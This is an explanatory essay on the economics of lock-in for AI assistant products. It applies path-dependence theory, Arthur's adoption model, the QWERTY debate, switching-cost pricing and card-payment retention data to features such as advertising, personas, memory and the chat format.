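# Which Features of Conversational AI Products Are Likely to Lock In, and When

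## What it means for a feature of an AI assistant to lock in

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language, typed or spoken, and can often carry out tasks such as searching the web or writing software. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to produce more of it. Users interact with a product built around the model, and the company selling it must make many decisions that the model doesn't determine, such as what to charge, what manner the assistant should have, and what it should remember. Some of those decisions will stay easy to change. Others may gradually become impractical for almost anyone to reverse, which economists call lock-in.

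These decisions now affect a lot of people. ChatGPT reaches more than 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026). Gemini has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). In the United States, 56% of adults used generative AI by late 2025, according to a figure cited in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026).

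### What the companies are choosing

Money comes first because it shapes much of the rest. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, sales to large organisations, and fees for its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Advertising, the newest, began on ChatGPT in February 2026 and had reached 89 countries by October. More than 100 million ChatGPT users pay, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from DoNews that relays Bloomberg. That is roughly one in twelve weekly users, so OpenAI needs money from elsewhere to serve the rest.

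The persona is the assistant's stable manner and dispositions, such as how warm it is, how readily it defers to the user, and how often it refuses. Memory is what the assistant stores about a user across conversations and uses in later ones. Developer interfaces let other companies build products on the assistant's models, so they matter even to people who may never open the chat app. More than 9 million developers a month build on Google's models, according to Prokerala's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026). Defaults determine which assistant opens when someone holds down a phone button, and which settings stay on unless someone turns them off.

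The last choice is the chat format itself, in which the user types a message into a box, gets a reply, and types another. It is easy to overlook because it seems to be what an AI assistant is. The format is still changing, though. *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* (Southern, 2026) reports that 63% of Gemini's users now talk to it aloud.

### Path dependence and the terms around it

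An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences. The economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates this with railway gauge, the distance between the rails. George Stephenson, the British engineer, had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on the coal tramways of a few mines near Newcastle, and he kept it when he built railways. Most engineers since have favoured a broader gauge, and in the late nineteenth century an important minority wanted a narrower one. Yet more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's gauge, which can't be explained without the history of those tramways.

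Part of the reason is increasing returns to adoption, which means that a product becomes more attractive, or cheaper to supply, as more people use it. A telephone is more useful to its owner when more of the owner's friends have one. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls this a direct network effect and distinguishes it from an indirect one, which works through a second market. For example, computer buyers benefit when more people buy the same computer because the additional users attract software developers. Returns can also increase on the supply side, as producers learn from experience. For assistants, the indirect network effect seems the better candidate, because a large audience gives developers a reason to build add-ons, while it is not obvious that a person's chats improve when others sign up.

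A switching cost is what a user loses or must redo when moving from one provider to another. Someone who changes banks, even for a better account, has to set up their standing orders, salary details and saved card numbers in online shops again. Klemperer describes this more generally as an investment specific to the current seller, which the customer would have to make again with any new one.

Reversal cost is a broader notion. It is what undoing a choice *at a given date* would take in money, time, lost users or political effort. Moving a wall socket takes no work while the house is still a drawing. It takes an hour if the walls are not yet plastered, and after that it also means repairing and repainting the wall. The reversal cost rises because other work has been done around the socket.

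Finally, a choice is locked in when changing it has become so much harder than it once was that change is unlikely even if something better exists. National plug shapes are an example. A competent engineer could probably improve on most of them, but every appliance in the country would then have the wrong pins. A choice that was always hard to change does not count as locked in, because lock-in requires an earlier time when changing it was fairly easy. That earlier time is the intervention window.

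### Tied to a company, or tied to a way of doing things

People who worry about AI lock-in often mean one of two things. Provider lock-in is when a user or business cannot easily leave one company's assistant. Feature lock-in is when a design or business choice persists across the whole industry, whichever provider the user picks.

A feature can lock in across an industry even when customers are not locked in to a provider, and customers can be locked in when the industry's features are not. Suppose there were five assistants with no contracts and free export of all stored data, and users could switch between them instantly. If all five carried advertising, users could not avoid it by switching. By contrast, a law firm that has built its document system on one company's API and would need a year to move has a serious problem with its provider, even if assistants across the industry still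 differ in how they charge and behave.

Recent figures bear on the first worry. Fortune (2026) reported data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. The American users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed in March 2026 used 2.6 different AI products on average, and one in ten used five or more. Using competing providers at the same time is called multihoming. Neither figure measures how many people switched assistants, since a leader's share also falls when new users start elsewhere. Still, they make it hard to argue that the first big provider has locked in the market. They are not evidence about whether advertising, warm personas or the chat box will last.

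Easy switching between providers could even help a feature spread. Suppose most people will not pay for an assistant and advertising revenue funds a better free version. A company that refuses advertising then has the worse free product, and users who can switch easily will leave. Easy switching protects users from a provider that is worse than its rivals. But if every provider has made the same choice, users have no better option, and a rule that makes switching easier does not solve this problem, however useful it is otherwise.

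The two also differ in who can end them. A customer willing to take the trouble can change banks alone, but a railway could not usefully change its gauge alone, because its trains had to run on its neighbours' track. Puffert notes that lines were reluctant to convert unless their neighbours did too, so the railways had to reach agreement as well as pay for the rails. Feature lock-in will often be of this second sort, but not always. A company that regrets its assistant's persona might be able to change it alone.

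### When lock-in is a mistake

Something can lock in without being bad. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), which they wrote to counter what they saw as loose talk on the subject.

The first degree is harmless. For example, someone parts their hair on the left one morning for no reason and does so for life. In the second degree, people choose sensibly given what they know, but later learn that another path would have been better and regret their choice. In the third degree, the outcome is inefficient and was avoidable, because at some date people could feasibly have recognised and reached a better result but did not. More formally, they take an action when they already know of an alternative whose total benefits to society, discounted to the present, are greater.

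Their illustration is the contest of the 1970s and 1980s between two incompatible formats for home video, VHS and Beta, which VHS won. If the formats were about equally good, the result was path dependence of the first degree. If Beta turned out better in ways that buyers could not have foreseen, second. If most buyers already preferred Beta but each was unaware that the others did too, and so a slim early lead for VHS grew into dominance, that would be third. (Liebowitz and Margolis think the real story was none of these sad ones. VHS tapes ran longer, and buyers wanted that.)

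They count only the third degree as a market failure, so only that could justify intervention. They doubt it happens often, because someone would have to know enough to see the better choice and yet fail to make money by steering people towards it. They also don't count an outcome as a mistake if nobody fixed it because getting everyone to agree would have cost more than it was worth.

This test is probably too demanding for new technology. Puffert replies that the cases that interest historians typically involve poor foresight, so under this grading they count as second-degree and no one is at fault. The economist Paul David had pointed out in the 1980s that lock-in can matter because it happens too fast, before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves discuss a model by Robin Cowan in which people learn how good a technology is only by trying it, and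 people choosing separately may settle on one before they have tried enough. A planner who counted the value of learning could do better, so they class this outcome as third-degree, an avoidable error. Ignorance is therefore an excuse only where finding out would not have been worth the effort. If the industry settles on a very deferential persona and people later regret it, whether the error was avoidable will depend largely on whether a timely trial could have shown the harm.

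Puffert also objects that the three degrees don't account for who wins and who loses. He is thinking of firms that compete to set a standard, but the objection applies to users too. Advertising in assistants might raise total benefits, counting advertisers and the people who get a free service, while leaving some users with worse advice. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, there would be nothing to correct. A government might reasonably disagree, but on grounds of fairness or public trust rather than inefficiency.

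The third degree gives the clearest case for acting. The second supports the smaller steps of running trials and keeping alternatives available until the results are in. The first gives no reason to act, unless the objection is to who gains. Liebowitz and Margolis count an error as third-degree if a feasible improvement existed at some time in the past, even when none exists today. A choice can therefore have been an avoidable mistake that is now too late to be worth undoing.

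### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" differently. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers several definitions and finds problems with most of them. The natural definition, a state that society cannot escape, leaves out some of the most worrying cases, in which powerful people could change things but never will. Another definition, a state that very probably persists, depends on what counts as the same state persisting. It also misses events that settle where things will end up even though much keeps changing in the meantime.

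MacAskill prefers the definition that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in *AGI and Lock-in*. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterward. MacAskill concedes that there is no sharp cutoff, because the definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is notable or how far it must fall. On this view, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence.

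That definition includes neither cost nor efficiency, so it can give a different answer from one based on the cost of reversal. Suppose that by 2028 every well-informed observer gives a 95% chance that free assistants will carry advertising for good because it is profitable, though any company could switch it off in a week. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would say that advertising has locked in, because the long-run outcome has become predictable. An economist who looks at reversal cost would say that companies are freely repeating a choice they like. Conversely, thousands of businesses might be unable to leave a developer interface without ruinous expense, while everyone expects some new technology to replace it within a few years. The interface is then locked in by cost, but the long-run outcome is no more predictable than before.

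The cost-based definition is easier to use for consumer products. Engineers and accountants can at least estimate what a reversal would take, whereas estimates of long-run probabilities are mostly opinion. MacAskill is also concerned with effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and the effects of a pricing plan are unlikely to last that long. The probability-based definition is still a useful check because it includes choices that people are free to change but won't.

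### Three questions for each feature

A feature is locking in only if something makes it harder to reverse as time passes. Without that, it may still last. Puffert takes from David's early articles three conditions that together produce lock-in: parts have to fit one another, as wheels fit track; a common technique becomes more useful as more people use it; and investments in equipment or skill are hard to take back. An explanation of how an assistant's feature locks in should be about as concrete. "People are getting used to it" is a start, but the explanation should also specify what they would have to relearn or give up.

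The cost of reversal can grow faster or slower than use of the product. Requests through Google's APIs rose 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute, according to Rijo. If a developer can redirect all those requests to a rival by editing a few lines, traffic could double while the cost of moving stayed about the same. If every new customer also rebuilds its internal systems around one interface, the cost may grow faster than traffic. It also matters how long the cost lasts. Where the only obstacle is old equipment, it lasts no longer than the equipment. Stephenson's railway gauge, by contrast, has outlasted every rail and wagon first built to it, because each replacement had to fit the parts that were not yet worn out.

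Lock-in also depends on who could still reverse the feature. A change that is out of reach for a single user may be routine for a large company, and one that no company would make alone may be feasible if all of them act together, by agreement or because a regulator requires it. As reversal gets harder, usually fewer people can do it. Early on, a product manager can reverse a choice in an afternoon. Later, the chief executive has to approve the change and accept a quarter of poor results, and later still perhaps only a government can force it. The company best placed to undo a feature is also often the one that earns money from it, so the practical difficulty of reversal includes whatever it takes to change that company's mind.

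## How early adoption can decide which technology wins

Increasing returns are the best-studied reason a choice becomes harder to reverse as more people make it. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of this process. He first presented it in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. IIASA, the Austrian institute that issued the working paper, counts 14 rewrites between the two.

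Arthur begins with an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. At first they drive on both. Once one side gets well ahead by chance, it becomes safer, and other drivers join it until everyone drives on that side. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one.

### A race between two technologies

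In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People come to the market one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must immediately pick A or B and keep it. Half lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. Each adoption of a technology raises its value to the next person by a fixed amount, r.

For someone who leans towards A, the payoffs are:

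- from A: a + r × (number who have already chosen A)
- from B: b + r × (number who have already chosen B)

For people who lean towards A, a is larger than b, and the difference is the preference gap. Subtracting the second line from the first gives A's advantage over B, which equals the preference gap plus r times A's lead. A's lead is negative when B is ahead, so once B's lead exceeds the preference gap divided by r, A's advantage falls below zero, and from then on even people who lean towards A choose B. The same reasoning applies in reverse to people who lean towards B.

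As long as A's lead stays between those two limits, everyone follows their own taste, so the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each adoption. Once it reaches either limit, both sorts of people choose the same technology, and that technology's lead can only grow. Mathematicians call such limits absorbing barriers.

Suppose the preference gap is 10 and r is 0.5. A lead of 20 is then worth 20 × 0.5 = 10, which just cancels the gap, so the barriers lie at about plus and minus 20. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies the gambler's ruin, a classic problem in probability, to this case. A random walk typically covers a distance equal to the square root of the number of steps, so reaching a barrier takes about 20 × 20 = 400 adoptions on average. About one in ten markets locks in within 100 adoptions, and about one in ten is still open after 800.

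A technology that is 10 ahead is halfway to the barrier. It is 10 steps from winning and 30 from losing, so it has a 75% chance of winning, and its rival still has a 25% chance.

| r (preference gap of 10) | Lead that locks the market | Average adoptions until lock-in | Chance that a lead of 5 wins | Chance that A wins from a level start if 55% lean towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 1,600 | 56% | over 99.9% |
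| 0.5 | 20 | 400 | 63% | 98% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 75% | 88% |

The third and fourth columns assume that tastes are evenly split. Doubling r from 0.5 to 1 halves the distance to the barriers and cuts the average time to reach them to a quarter, but it also makes the outcome depend more on chance. A technology that 55% of people prefer will nearly always win when the barriers are far away, but it loses about one time in eight when they are close. Halving the preference gap has the same effect as doubling r, so the choices that lock in fastest may be ones where people had only weak preferences at the start.

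The length of the intervention window therefore depends on how strong the returns are. In the model, this length is a number of adoptions, not a period of time. Four hundred adoptions take more than a year at one a day, but four days at a hundred a day. A claim that a window will close in two years is also a forecast of how fast adoption will be.

In the model, lock-in also becomes more expensive to reverse as A's lead grows. When the lead has just passed 20, a tiny subsidy would persuade the next person who leans towards B to choose B. At a lead of 100, that person would need a subsidy of 40, and someone who leans towards A would need 60. Arthur concludes that a government that clearly prefers one technology should support it from the outset. Later, a small subsidy achieves nothing, and one big enough to work may drive out the leading technology. He admits that governments often can't tell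 early on which technology will turn out better.

### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that people never switch after choosing a technology. If they can switch, early leads tend to shrink, because the leader has more users to lose and some of them will follow their own taste when they choose again. When returns to adoption are weak, switching therefore keeps the outcome open for longer. But if the lead still grows large enough that everyone chooses the leader whatever their taste, switching makes the leader take over faster, because existing users who choose again join it too.

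The model also assumes that returns never level off. Suppose instead that a technology stops improving after its first 15 adopters. At 0.5 per adopter, popularity can add at most 7.5, which is less than the preference gap of 10, so nobody abandons their favourite and there are no barriers. If the ceiling is higher, say at 60 adopters, the market can still tip early. But if both technologies reach 60 adopters before it tips, neither has any advantage left from its size, and they share the market for good. The outcome depends on whether returns level off before they outweigh people's differences in taste.

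Nobody owns either technology in the model, so nobody promotes one. Liebowitz and Margolis think this is the model's main weakness, and Puffert describes the example from Arthur that they use. In it, everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 with every ten. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with the same number of adoptions. Each person chooses the technology that is worth more at the time, so the outcome doesn't depend on bad luck.

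An owner of B could fix that by paying buyers to choose it. The first buyer would need about 6, and each later buyer a little less. The payments could stop after 20 sales, when B would be worth as much as an A that nobody had adopted. They would total about 63, which the owner could earn back by raising the price later. This objection is good wherever a company owns the better technology and can tell that it will improve, but weaker if nobody knows that yet. An owner can also use the same tactic to get a worse technology adopted, particularly if the better one has no owner to respond.

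Arthur restricted the model to methods that are open to everyone, so it better describes how a feature could lock in across the industry than how one company could win. ChatGPT and Gemini have wealthy owners, but nobody owns the chat format or the use of advertising to pay for free users. If a company spent heavily to get people used to a better format, its rivals might copy it the following month.

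A converter also weakens lock-in. If it lets users of A work perfectly with users of B, both technologies benefit equally from every adopter, so a lead stops mattering and people go back to choosing the one they like. If the converter is partial, so that each user of one technology counts as half a user of the other, the effective r falls by half, the barriers move from 20 to 40, and the average window grows from 400 adoptions to 1,600.

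In *Unlocking Technology*, Spulber (2008) argues against lock-in in general, partly because companies in network industries usually have good reason to make their products work together. He argues that they also find ways to coordinate large numbers of customers. He cites as a false alarm the European Commission's prediction that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate other players, which Adobe's Flash Player and Apple's iTunes soon proved wrong. Converters work well for files and phone calls, but a manual skill such as typing is much harder to convert.

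### The keyboard dispute

The most famous argument about lock-in concerns one such skill, typing. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) asks why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard still follows a design from the 1870s. On early typewriters, the metal bars that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams, and Remington put the machine on sale. It nearly failed, and by 1880 the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon introduced typewriters without these bars, some with a layout whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

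David thinks QWERTY won because of touch typing, which came in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted to train on the machines that offices had. Changing a machine's layout was also getting cheaper for manufacturers, while retraining a typist remained expensive. So between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival designs began to offer QWERTY as an option.

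QWERTY was a case of feature lock-in without provider lock-in. Remington didn't hold on to the market, and an office could buy typewriters from any manufacturer, but the keyboard would be the same. QWERTY became universal partly because manufacturers could easily switch to it.

David also said that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He cited the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, and in particular wartime tests in which the US Navy reported that retraining typists paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that they had found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse. *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), a popular version of their paper, describes how they tried many libraries before finding a copy of the Navy report with an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont.

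The Navy's report was flawed. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak machines sped up from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%, while 18 others who practised on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Navy compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, and the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to hide almost half of the QWERTY typists' improvement. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the keyboard, seems to have run the experiment himself.

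A more careful government test in the 1950s favored QWERTY. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on a Dvorak keyboard. They then trained in parallel with ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. Liebowitz and Margolis add that few computer users change their keyboard layout, even though they can now do so for free.

That is strong evidence that an office shouldn't retrain its staff. It is weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn, because everyone in the test already knew QWERTY, and high retraining costs are what we would expect if QWERTY had locked in. Still, Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most, so the world has probably not lost much by keeping QWERTY.

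The two sides largely failed to address each other's arguments about how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists on rival machines won many speed contests, and they argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis didn't show that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered. The dispute continues with Galbraith and Kay (2025), who argue in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* that the layout was a deliberate and efficient design, and that its makers partly hid its advantages. On balance, QWERTY is a believable example of early adoption settling an industry's design for more than a century, though it is a poor example of the market choosing something much worse.

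### Do groups get stuck in a laboratory?

Historical cases seldom provide a clear measure of which technology was better, but an experimenter can decide this in advance. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had volunteers choose between two platforms, one of which paid more if everybody used it. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010), 80 participants played in groups of four for 15 rounds at a time. One platform, usually the worse one, had a monopoly for the first third of the rounds, after which people could choose freely.

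No group got stuck on the worse platform in any of the 60 contests. When the better platform arrived late and cost more to join, it gained ground more slowly but still had 90% of the market after four rounds. *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the whole theory should probably be abandoned, except possibly for languages, which are truly hard to switch.

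Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway and found that the good result was fragile. Each group had two types of player, roughly like buyers and sellers, with two players of each type. Players did better when their platform had more of the other type and fewer of their own. In one version, each player earned 9 points after the fee if all four met on the better platform, and 7 if they all met on the worse one. With these payoffs, the better platform's share stayed above 80% after the first few free rounds, much as Hossain and Morgan had found.

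Heggedal and Helland then changed only one reward. A player who was on the worse platform with both players of the other type and no competitor now got 24 points before the fee, up from 13. The better platform's share was below 30% in the last ten rounds, though by standard theory the change should have made no difference. Nobody could expect to keep the higher reward for long, because the competitor would do better by joining too. Starting with the worse platform also lowered the chance that a player would choose the better one by about 10 percentage points.

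These groups didn't settle on either platform. In the final set of rounds, players with the raised payoff switched platforms between rounds 27% of the time, compared with 4% for players with the original payoffs. A chance of unusually high profit can evidently keep a small market from converging on one platform.

A head start alone is therefore a weak advantage when people can switch freely every round and can see what each option pays. Someone trying out a second free assistant is in much the same position, but David's typists had months of practice to lose. Players in both experiments also didn't have to discover for themselves which platform was better. Experiments in which buyers arrive in two stages are more like Arthur's model. *Product adoption and pricing with network externalities* reports that, where early buyers had built a strong network around one technology, more than 80% of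 later buyers chose it, usually at a higher price. Those buyers may have been right to pay more, since the bigger network was worth something to them.

### Which of these returns AI assistants have

Economies of scale are the easiest to see. A company pays to train a model once, so the training cost per user falls as more people use it. But every answer takes computing power, so another million users cost real money, unlike another million copies of a finished program. There may also be diminishing returns. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Assistants could similarly become more expensive to run if demand for chips and electricity outgrows supply. Economies of scale favor big companies, whether or not they were first. Google, for example, could pay for Gemini with money from its already enormous search business.

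Conversational AI products have some direct network effects, but these are weaker than those from developers' add-ons. Colleagues benefit from sharing projects inside one assistant, and people pass on tips about how to phrase requests.

Learning from user data is the hardest to judge. People rate answers, rephrase questions the assistant misunderstood, and keep or discard the code it wrote. A company can train its next model on these signals, and a better model brings in more users, who produce more data. If this loop were strong and never faded, an early leader would be nearly impossible to catch.

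The benefit of more user data probably fades as the data accumulates, at least for common requests. Suppose a company wants to know which of two styles of answer people prefer. With 10,000 ratings, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point. With a million it is about 0.1, and with 100 million about 0.01, by which time no user could notice the improvement. More data stays useful for longer with rare requests. If only a few of an assistant's users write in Icelandic or work with an obscure accounting package, the company may still have something to learn from every one of them. A smaller rival can make up for part of its shortage of user data by paying experts to write and grade answers.

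There is little public evidence on how much user data improves an assistant. A clean test would be to train the same model several times on different amounts of user data and compare the results, but only the companies have enough data to do that at full scale. Market shares are an indirect check. ChatGPT began 2025 with by far the most app users, and so presumably the most conversations to learn from, yet it lost about a third of its market share within a year. In Arthur's model, a technology that has locked in the market takes every new adopter, so its share can only rise. Google had other advantages, such as its control of Android phones, so these market shares can't show that user data is worth little. But they make it unlikely that the first company to collect a lot of it becomes unbeatable.

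User data could do more to lock in features than companies do. An assistant collects data only about the designs people use. If every company offers a chat box and a friendly manner, they all learn how to improve those features and learn little about the alternatives. The technologies Arthur describes also improve through use, while the neglected one stays as crude as it was at the start. Even small trials of other designs would help, because the early gains from data are the largest.

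Luck tends to cancel out among a billion users who each choose for themselves. After a billion coin tosses, the typical lead is about 32,000, or 0.003% of the total, so chance in the order of individual choices can't explain why one assistant is tens of percentage points ahead of another. But a handful of companies decide what features assistants have, and they watch one another closely. Suppose each company that adopts a design makes it more attractive to the others, because users learn to expect it and engineers learn to build it. Suppose also that a lead of two companies is enough to outweigh the preferences of the rest. By the same arithmetic as before, the window then lasts four decisions on average.

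## How easily users leave one assistant for another

In Arthur's model, people choose only once. Subscribers to an AI assistant can reconsider every month, and people using a free one can try another at any time. How often users leave is the most direct evidence about provider lock-in.

### When moving is worth the trouble

A switching cost doesn't prevent people from moving, but it sets a minimum that a rival has to beat. In the simplest model, a user moves when:

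advantage per month × months the advantage will last > switching cost

Suppose a ChatGPT user would get $5 a month more value from Claude, after allowing for any difference in price. Switching would take three hours of copying files and rewriting instructions, and they value their time at $10 an hour, so the switching cost is $30. They should switch if they expect Claude to stay ahead for more than six months. If they expect ChatGPT to catch up in three months, switching would gain them $15 and cost them $30, so it makes sense to stay with ChatGPT even though they prefer Claude.

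Rapid progress therefore both encourages and discourages switching. New models give people more occasions to leave, but they also shorten the time any assistant stays ahead. If a lead has a one-in-five chance of ending each month, it lasts five months on average, so an advantage worth $5 a month to a user is worth only $25 in total. A fairly small switching cost can then keep people where they are.

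Users can also add a second assistant without giving up the first. A paid plan typically costs about $20 a month, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, but there are also free versions. After a few weeks of using both, users have learned how the new one works, so dropping the old one takes less effort. However, the information the old assistant has stored about them may still be hard to move, and it keeps growing.

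### Cheap at first, expensive later

The economist Paul Klemperer worked out how switching costs affect prices in the 1980s, and later returned to the subject with Joseph Farrell. Two periods are enough to show their basic argument. Suppose two companies sell identical assistants that each cost $10 per customer per period to run, and switching from one to the other costs a customer $6.

In the second period, a company can charge its existing customers up to $16, because the rival won't sell below $10 and switching would cost them another $6. Each existing customer brings in a profit of $6. In the first period, when nobody has an assistant yet, both companies expect this profit and undercut each other until the price reaches $4. The customer pays $4 and then $16, which together equal the cost of providing two periods of service.

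Competition is fierce in the first period and weak in the second, though the number of companies hasn't changed. Customers in this example don't pay more in total, but switching costs can still hurt them. Some may have thought $4 was the normal price. Switching costs can also keep customers using a worse product. If a newcomer enters in the second period with an assistant worth $5 more to everyone, the old provider can cut its price to $11, keep all its customers and still make a profit.

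Cheap plans and generous free versions are poor evidence that users can easily leave. Companies would offer them if switching were easy and competition kept prices low permanently, but also if they expected to raise prices later on customers who were locked in. To tell which is happening, we have to look at what customers do after they have used an assistant for a while.

Prices also depend on timing, because companies usually charge old and new customers the same amount. While many new customers are still arriving, a high price would send them to a rival. Once most people have an assistant, a company has fewer newcomers to lose and more to gain from its existing customers by raising its price. Few people pay for an assistant yet, so the model predicts low prices for now, even if switching costs are high. Free users could later face tighter limits or more advertising instead of a higher price.

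### Customers who forget to cancel

Some customers stay only because their subscription renews automatically and they haven't noticed. In a company's accounts, they look the same as customers with a high switching cost. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied them by looking at what happens when a bank replaces a customer's payment card. The subscription then usually ends unless the customer gives the service the new card details.

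The study uses card records from August 2017 to December 2021 to examine ten large American subscription services, in categories such as entertainment, home security and newspapers. The main sample has 635,021 subscriptions whose owners got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. The share of customers still subscribed fell by about 2 percentage points in ordinary months and by 8 points a month around the time of a card replacement. Customers don't seem to have just moved their spending to another card, because their grocery and petrol purchases on the account recovered completely.

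Einav and colleagues then fitted two models to each service. In the first, customers cancel a subscription they no longer want only in months when they think about it. On average they think about it in 18% of months, and for one service in only 4.5%. In the second model, customers think about it every month, but cancelling takes effort, which is a switching cost. The second model fits almost as well, but some of its switching costs are implausibly large. For three services, the switching cost would have to be at least three times the average new customer's monthly benefit, net of price.

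Inertia raised revenue by an average of 87% in the model that attributes it to inattention and 120% in the model that attributes it to switching costs. For the most extreme service in the inattention model, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months, but would have lasted 3.9 months if customers had been paying attention.

The card records can't show which model is right. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, partly because a survey found that nearly 90% of people underestimated what they spend on subscriptions. The difference matters for policy because making stored data easier to export does nothing for customers who have forgotten they are paying, while asking them every six months whether they want to continue would help. In the inattention model, asking removes 45% of the extra revenue. Inattention is also a weak form of lock-in, if it is one at all, because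 a customer who notices the charge after two years can cancel as easily as after two months.

These records predate ChatGPT. People who use an assistant every day are unlikely to forget their subscription, but someone who subscribed for one project might. A retention rate, the share of customers still with a provider after a stated period, overstates how attached customers are because it includes some who have just forgotten to cancel.

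### What card payments show about AI subscribers

Even so, retention is low. The best evidence is *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which uses US credit and debit card records from January 2021 to April 2026, covering 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions. The records come from the payments company Fiserv, for which one of the researchers, Vincent Yao, is a paid consultant. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, explains that the study's main analysis uses only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to make it more likely to capture their main card. That leaves 82 million consumers.

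In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid for a product from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, which makes Grok. 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. People under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people, and those earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely as those earning under $50,000. Nearly all subscribers had plans costing $30 a month or less.

Between 20% and 45% of customers were still paying after a year, depending on the provider. The table combines the more detailed figures for new customers from Kitson's *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (2026) with those from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). Their figures for Google differ slightly.

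| Provider | Still paying after 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| xAI | 65% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 65% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Google | | | | 20–25% |

*Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the same data, Netflix and Spotify kept about 70% of their customers for a year. Streaming services have films and shows that their rivals lack, whereas most assistants can do much the same things.

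Some users who left one assistant went to a competitor. Kitson reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic released a better model, the share of its rival's customers who started paying for it rose by about 25% that month and 23% the next. These are relative increases, and the share itself may be small. If 2% of customers normally did so each month, a release would raise that to 2.5%. The number of Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6, but some of them may never have paid for an assistant before. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, which uses app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, finds that big launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole market, with little sign that the leading assistants took users from one another. Both findings can be true if releases attract many new users and a smaller number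 of switchers.

Paying for several assistants at once is common, but Egan and colleagues find that it has become less so as the models have improved. The more likely reason is that each assistant now does enough that fewer people need a second. The decline could also be a sign of lock-in, but customers move more when a rival releases a new model, which they wouldn't do if they were locked in.

### How the demand model works

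Egan and colleagues built a model of demand to measure how readily people swap one assistant for another. A person who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude might do so because each makes the other more useful, or because they like AI and would pay for any assistant. The difference matters for competition because a price cut by one company helps the other if the products work better together, but takes customers from it if they are alternatives.

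Following a method that the economist Matthew Gentzkow published in 2007, the model gives each person a value for each service, and adds an extra term for having both:

value of both = value of ChatGPT + value of Claude + interaction

A negative interaction means the services are substitutes. The researchers can estimate it because they observe the same people over many months. Someone who likes AI in general but treats the services as substitutes might pay for ChatGPT in some months and Claude in others, whereas people would tend to pay for both in the same months if the two worked better together.

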